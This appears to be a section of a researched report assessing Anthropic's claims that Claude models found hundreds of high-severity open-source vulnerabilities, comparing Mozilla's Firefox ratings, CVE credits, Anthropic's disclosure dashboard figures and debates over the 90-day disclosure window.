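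Ptacek and Robinson both describe the work as looking for known patterns. Robinson considers this a limit on what models can discover, while Ptacek considers it a reason to expect them to do well. On the February findings, Ptacek has the better argument, because a familiar mistake in widely used software can still do serious harm.

Ptacek also asked why AI companies would fake such results when they have enough money to pay for real ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic invented the flaws, but it is less convincing on the ratings, since a company can find 500 real flaws and still overrate some by calling them all high-severity. lebovic, who started another forum thread about the post, agreed that it "reads like marketing" but considered Opus 4.6 a real improvement for security research.

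### Firefox, where Mozilla did the grading

In Anthropic's Firefox project of early 2026, the browser's owner, Mozilla, decided how serious the findings were. Ben Asher and colleagues report that the model found its first vulnerability after twenty minutes, in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript code from web pages. The team later scanned nearly 6,000 source files.

Mozilla gave a high severity rating to 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities that the model found in two weeks. The Portugal Post (2026) reports that seven of the others were rated moderate and one low. Ben Asher and colleagues put the 14 at almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025.

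Mozilla wrote in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* that the reports came with small test cases, which let its security team reproduce each problem quickly. Its engineers checked the findings and began fixing the flaws within hours. Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 148 lists each flaw with its CVE number and an impact rating, the same format it used for flaws reported by other researchers (Mozilla, 2026). Readers can therefore look up individual ratings for these flaws, but not for the 500.

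Mozilla knows which parts of its browser a hostile website can reach, and it had little reason to exaggerate flaws in its own product, so its ratings are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can find serious vulnerabilities in software that people have tested heavily for decades. The ratings also make it more plausible that many of the February findings were serious.

The Firefox vulnerabilities don't show how serious the flaws in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF were. A browser runs code from any website its user visits, so an attacker can reach a memory error in its JavaScript engine far more easily than one that requires a smart card or an image that hardly compresses. Mozilla also rated eight of the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities below high severity, even though they were real security flaws in a very exposed program.

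About 90 of Anthropic's 112 Firefox reports described crashes, logic errors and other problems that were not security issues, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The Firefox figures don't give a false-positive rate for the 500, because Mozilla had asked for unchecked findings. But they are a reason for caution about Ghostscript, where Anthropic has reported only a crash.

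Ghostscript's developers could rate the severity of the font flaw, as Mozilla did for the flaws in Firefox. If one of the two CVEs they applied for with version 10.07.0 covers the font flaw, its CVE entry will probably include the first independent severity score for any of the three flaws.

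## What became public about the other findings

Carlini and colleagues named only three projects in February. They did not list the rest of the 500 flaws because they had only begun telling maintainers, and a list would have shown attackers where to look. By November 2026 outsiders could look up about a hundred CVEs for flaws that Claude had found, but apart from the original three, they could not tell which flaws belonged to the 500.

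### CVE credits in April

Malcolm had wondered in February whether the unnamed findings lacked CVEs. In April the security company VulnCheck searched the CVE catalogue for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 were about flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners: 28 for Firefox, from the separate project with Mozilla, nine for the encryption library wolfSSL, and one each for the web server NGINX, the operating system FreeBSD and the encryption library OpenSSL.

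None of the 40 flaws was in Ghostscript, OpenSC or CGIF. Of the twelve outside Firefox, nine were credited to Calif, a security firm that ran its own bug-hunting programme with Claude, and Anthropic attributed the FreeBSD flaw to the later model, Mythos Preview. So very few of the flaws in the catalogue were likely to have come from the February search.

A search like this misses some findings because the organisations that assign CVEs record credits differently, and any flaw that maintainers fix without a CVE won't appear. VulnCheck suggested that Anthropic publish all its advisories in one place.

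### How the disclosure dashboard works

On 22 May Anthropic announced a public dashboard in an update on Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software with Mythos Preview. The dashboard includes a ledger in which each finding first appears only as a hash and a date. After someone reports the flaw to the maintainer, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the discovery date. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and the kind of flaw, and normally releases the full record.

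Nobody can recover the text from its hash, so the hash doesn't help attackers, but readers can use it to check whether a released record has changed, as with the CGIF entry. Anthropic says it never removes a hash. If it edits a record, it adds a new hash and marks the old one as withdrawn.

Sealing a record protects only what it contained at the time, and some records contain very little. Anthropic released one such record with a report on six Ghostscript flaws. Its title describes a single flaw, and it has fields for that flaw's kind and severity, but the description, location and technical details are blank. Readers cannot use it to check the report's claims about the other five.

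The dates are also less certain than the hashes. Anthropic takes the date beside each hash from its own records, and warns that it can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared on the page. The CGIF record is dated 8 May, but the dashboard didn't open until 22 May. Outsiders could not have relied on that hash before then unless Anthropic had posted it elsewhere.

### The totals

By "disclosed", Anthropic means reported to a maintainer, which is not the same as made public. The table uses the plainer word.

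| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the November reports, so most of them knew about the flaws even where they had not yet fixed them. "Patched" is ambiguous here, as it was for Ghostscript and OpenSC. On the dashboard, Anthropic describes patches as fixes that maintainers have "created and released", but in its glossary a patch only has to have "landed", which could mean a commit that is not in any release.

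Anthropic's May and November figures for catalogue entries are not comparable. In May, it wrote that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE or a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice published through the code-hosting site GitHub. In November, it counted the entries themselves, 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, across all findings, patched or not, and a single flaw can have several. Only 95 of the 230 CVEs appeared on the page. The others were for findings whose disclosure window was still open, or had records that the assigning organisation had not published.

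The November page also compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly in 88% of cases, but the firms lowered 132 of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, mostly to high. The firms agreed with 96% of Claude's high ratings, which makes the "high-severity" label on the February findings somewhat more credible, although the firms work for Anthropic and were mostly reviewing the output of later models.

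### Why the totals do not describe the February 500

The dashboard's November totals cover flaws that several Claude models found between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026, so the 12% listed as fixed is not a measure of progress on the February findings alone. The totals probably include some of the 500 flaws from the February post, since the period begins three months before it, but 500 flaws would be at most a tenth of the reports.

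The two groups also differ in severity and in how they were checked. The team called all of the 500 high-severity and had a person validate each one. The dashboard includes flaws rated low, and Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of the November reports without an outside firm's check. The dashboard's November totals also leave out duplicates that the October totals included, so the two months are not strictly comparable.

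Readers also can't identify the February findings by model name. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with most published entries, including every one described below. It also credits that model with the CGIF flaw, which it dates to 18 December 2025. But in the May version of the dashboard, Anthropic wrote that it began using an early snapshot of Mythos Preview for this work in February 2026. If that is right, Mythos Preview did not find the CGIF flaw, and the February post, which credits Opus 4.6, is more likely correct. Other entries may contain the same mistake, so some of the 500 may be listed on the dashboard under Mythos Preview.

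VulnCheck credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with finding a stack overflow in OpenSC's code for PIV cards, and lists the first test version of 0.27.0 as containing the fix. Jelen announced that version on 24 February, so Carlini probably found the flaw before the February post or within three weeks of it. It could be one of the 500 flaws that Anthropic called high-severity, although VulnCheck scored it 1 out of 10. Nothing public confirms that it was on the list.

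### Entries for other libraries

The published entries cover a wide range of software. The table lists five of them, in four projects: wolfSSL; libjxl, which handles the JPEG XL image format; GraphicsMagick, a set of image-processing tools; and c-blosc2, which compresses numerical data. All dates are in 2026.

| Library | Kind of flaw | Claude's rating | Outside firm's rating | Report sent | Patch | Details public |
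|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | Stack overflow | High | High | 28 May | 28 May | 28 May |
| libjxl | Heap overflow | High | High | 9 April | 30 June | 17 August |
| libjxl | Heap overflow | Critical | Critical | 7 May | 1 July | 8 July |
| GraphicsMagick | Heap overflow | Critical | High | 31 May | 30 May | 18 August |
| c-blosc2 | Heap overflow | High | High | 27 March | 27 March | 17 August |

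Only the first of these has a rating from the maintainer. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X · wolfssl/wolfssl*, wolfSSL's developers rated the flaw medium, one level lower than Claude and Calif did. The flaw has two CVEs, so counting CVEs would overstate the number of flaws. The entry gives 28 May as the date of the report, acknowledgement, patch and publication, but that is more likely to be the day Anthropic completed its record than the day all four happened.

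The two libjxl entries appear to describe the same flaw. Anthropic placed the first in the code that writes a reconstructed JPEG file, and the second, *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the same location and a matching cause. Trail of Bits sent one report, and Ada Logics sent the other four weeks later. If the entries are duplicates, the two firms rated the same flaw differently, and libjxl's maintainers had to read two reports about it.

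The other two entries have odd dates. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) lists the same date for the report and the patch, which is possible if the report included a fix. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VTJ2W5KM · graphicsmagick/graphicsmagick* lists the patch one day before the report. A time zone difference or an informal message to the developers before the formal report could explain that gap.

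### Later findings in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF

Anthropic's models later found more flaws in Ghostscript. On 5 April Trail of Bits sent the developers six of them, all buffer overflows that it rated high severity. Anthropic dates the patch to 21 May and made the report public on 17 August. Two of the six were in the Type 2 font interpreter, where OSS-Fuzz had earlier found three underflows that only caused reads from the wrong place. The new flaws could cause writes outside a buffer.

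These reports came with much better evidence than the February post. People at Trail of Bits had confirmed each of the six flaws, and the firm supplied a proof of concept and a proposed patch for each. A maintainer could run the proof-of-concept file before and after applying the patch to check whether the error was gone.

The later OpenSC findings were less serious. Trail of Bits reported two stack overflows to the project on 25 March, and Anthropic dates both patches to 29 March. Claude and Trail of Bits rated each one medium severity, according to Anthropic's entries, including *ANT-2026-DD4RKCBA · opensc* (2026). Neither entry includes an input that triggers the flaw, and Anthropic labels both flaws as not yet reproduced by running the program.

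The third flaw, CVE-2026-40528, is in code that reads a configuration file when someone sets up a card. The official record, MITRE's *OpenSC &lt; 0.27.0 Buffer Overrun in do_key_value() via profile.c* (2026), lists its severity as 3.8 out of 10, or "low". VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE and the score, assumed that an attacker needs physical access and the victim's participation and can do only limited harm. Another listing, *OpenSC &lt; 0.27.0 Buffer Overrun in do_key_value() via profile.c* (2026), shows 7.8, or "high", without naming the assessor. *CVE-2026-40528 Detail* (2026), from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, notes that NIST's score differs from VulnCheck's, so the higher score may be NIST's.

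The 3.8 score seems closer to the real danger. Anthropic records that the maintainer also rated the flaw low, and most people never load a stranger's configuration file into a card tool.

The integer overflow in CGIF, CVE-2026-4985, became public seven weeks after Anthropic's post and is not known to be a Claude finding. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-4985 (GCVE-0-2026-4985)* (2026) credits a person called zzxzzb, and VulDB, which assigned the CVE, lists the same person as the submitter. Neither record mentions Anthropic. zzxzzb may have used an AI tool, but there is no public sign of it.

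CVE-2026-125396, a Ghostscript flaw that made news in November 2026, is also different from the one in the February post. It lets a malicious file escape Ghostscript's sandbox and run commands on a server, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026). The developers fixed it on 8 September, according to KBY Technologies' *Ghostscript CVE-2026-125396* (2026), about seven months after they patched the font flaw.

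### VulnCheck's criticisms of the dashboard

Garrity, who reviewed the dashboard for VulnCheck nearly three weeks after it opened, called it "a meaningful first step" but found many gaps. Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories, but the page listed only 27 fixed flaws, and none had been added since its launch. The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was missing, although it was the only CVE Anthropic had named when it announced Glasswing. All 27 flaws had CVEs, but only 14 of the entries listed them.

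Garrity also found that several patches were dated before Anthropic reported the flaws to the maintainers. The maintainers may have discovered those flaws themselves, or another researcher may have reported them first. The security company AISLE, for example, found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Users would have received these fixes without Anthropic's help, so crediting them to its programme would overstate what it achieved.

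Anthropic later addressed some of these complaints on the dashboard. By 2 November the page was on its fortieth revision and listed CVE-2026-4747 and the CVE for a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that Garrity had used as an example of a missing link. Anthropic now keeps wrong patch dates visible as corrections instead of deleting them, and counts a flaw as patched only if the patch came after the report. The ratings are still not supported by CVSS calculations.

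Publication remained slow in some cases. VulnCheck published CVE-2026-40528 on 29 May, but Anthropic did not reveal its own entry for that flaw until 17 August, 80 days later. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in prompt, detailed records because it sells products based on them, but readers can check most of its observations against the dashboard.

### Whether the 90-day window still works

In February, Carlini and colleagues warned that the usual 90-day disclosure window might become unworkable because of the number of flaws language models can find. The dashboard provides the first large set of figures for testing that warning.

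Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three a day. The overall patch rate of 12% overstates the problem because maintainers had received many of the reports only recently. The 1,596 reports from before 22 May are a fairer test, since all of them were at least 164 days old by 2 November. Anthropic knew of 629 patches in total by then. Even if all of them had fixed flaws from this older group, 967 of its reports, or 61%, would have had no known fix.

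Some of those 967 reports may not have needed a patch. Garrity notes that Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without validating them, at the maintainers' request, so some were probably false. Anthropic later removed others as duplicates, and it may not know about every patch. Still, these explanations would have to account for hundreds of reports for the 90-day window to look long enough.

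The individual entries are more encouraging, but they show only that 90 days can be enough to patch a flaw, not how often it is. Ghostscript's developers took 46 days, and the slower of the two libjxl patches took 82. Anthropic publishes many entries because a patch exists, so unpatched flaws are much less likely to appear.

Anthropic's publication deadlines are unclear. Garrity points out that Anthropic promises in its policy to publish after 90 days or after a patch, whichever comes first, but says elsewhere in the policy that it will generally wait 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details. The policy also allows a 14-day extension and wider exceptions. At the time of the review, ten findings had passed 90 days without publication, and another 168 were due to do the same within a month. Anthropic has not followed a consistent schedule for the published entries either.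 It released the details of one libjxl entry seven days after the patch, and those of CVE-2026-40528 after 141 days.

Waiting a long time to publish details of a patched flaw does little harm, and may help people who update slowly. Unpatched flaws are harder to handle. If a small project needs six months to write a fix, publishing on day 90 exposes its users. Waiting is also risky, because other people can now search the same code with similar models, as the OpenSSL case suggests. Garrity expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws and worried that attackers would as well. A longer window helps maintainers, but it is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

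The 90-day window does not begin until someone reports a flaw to its maintainers, so changing its length would not help with unreported flaws. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings that went through their review had reached maintainers. Anthropic attributes much of the delay to a lack of capacity. Some of the remaining 4,147 are flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers would choose not to fix.
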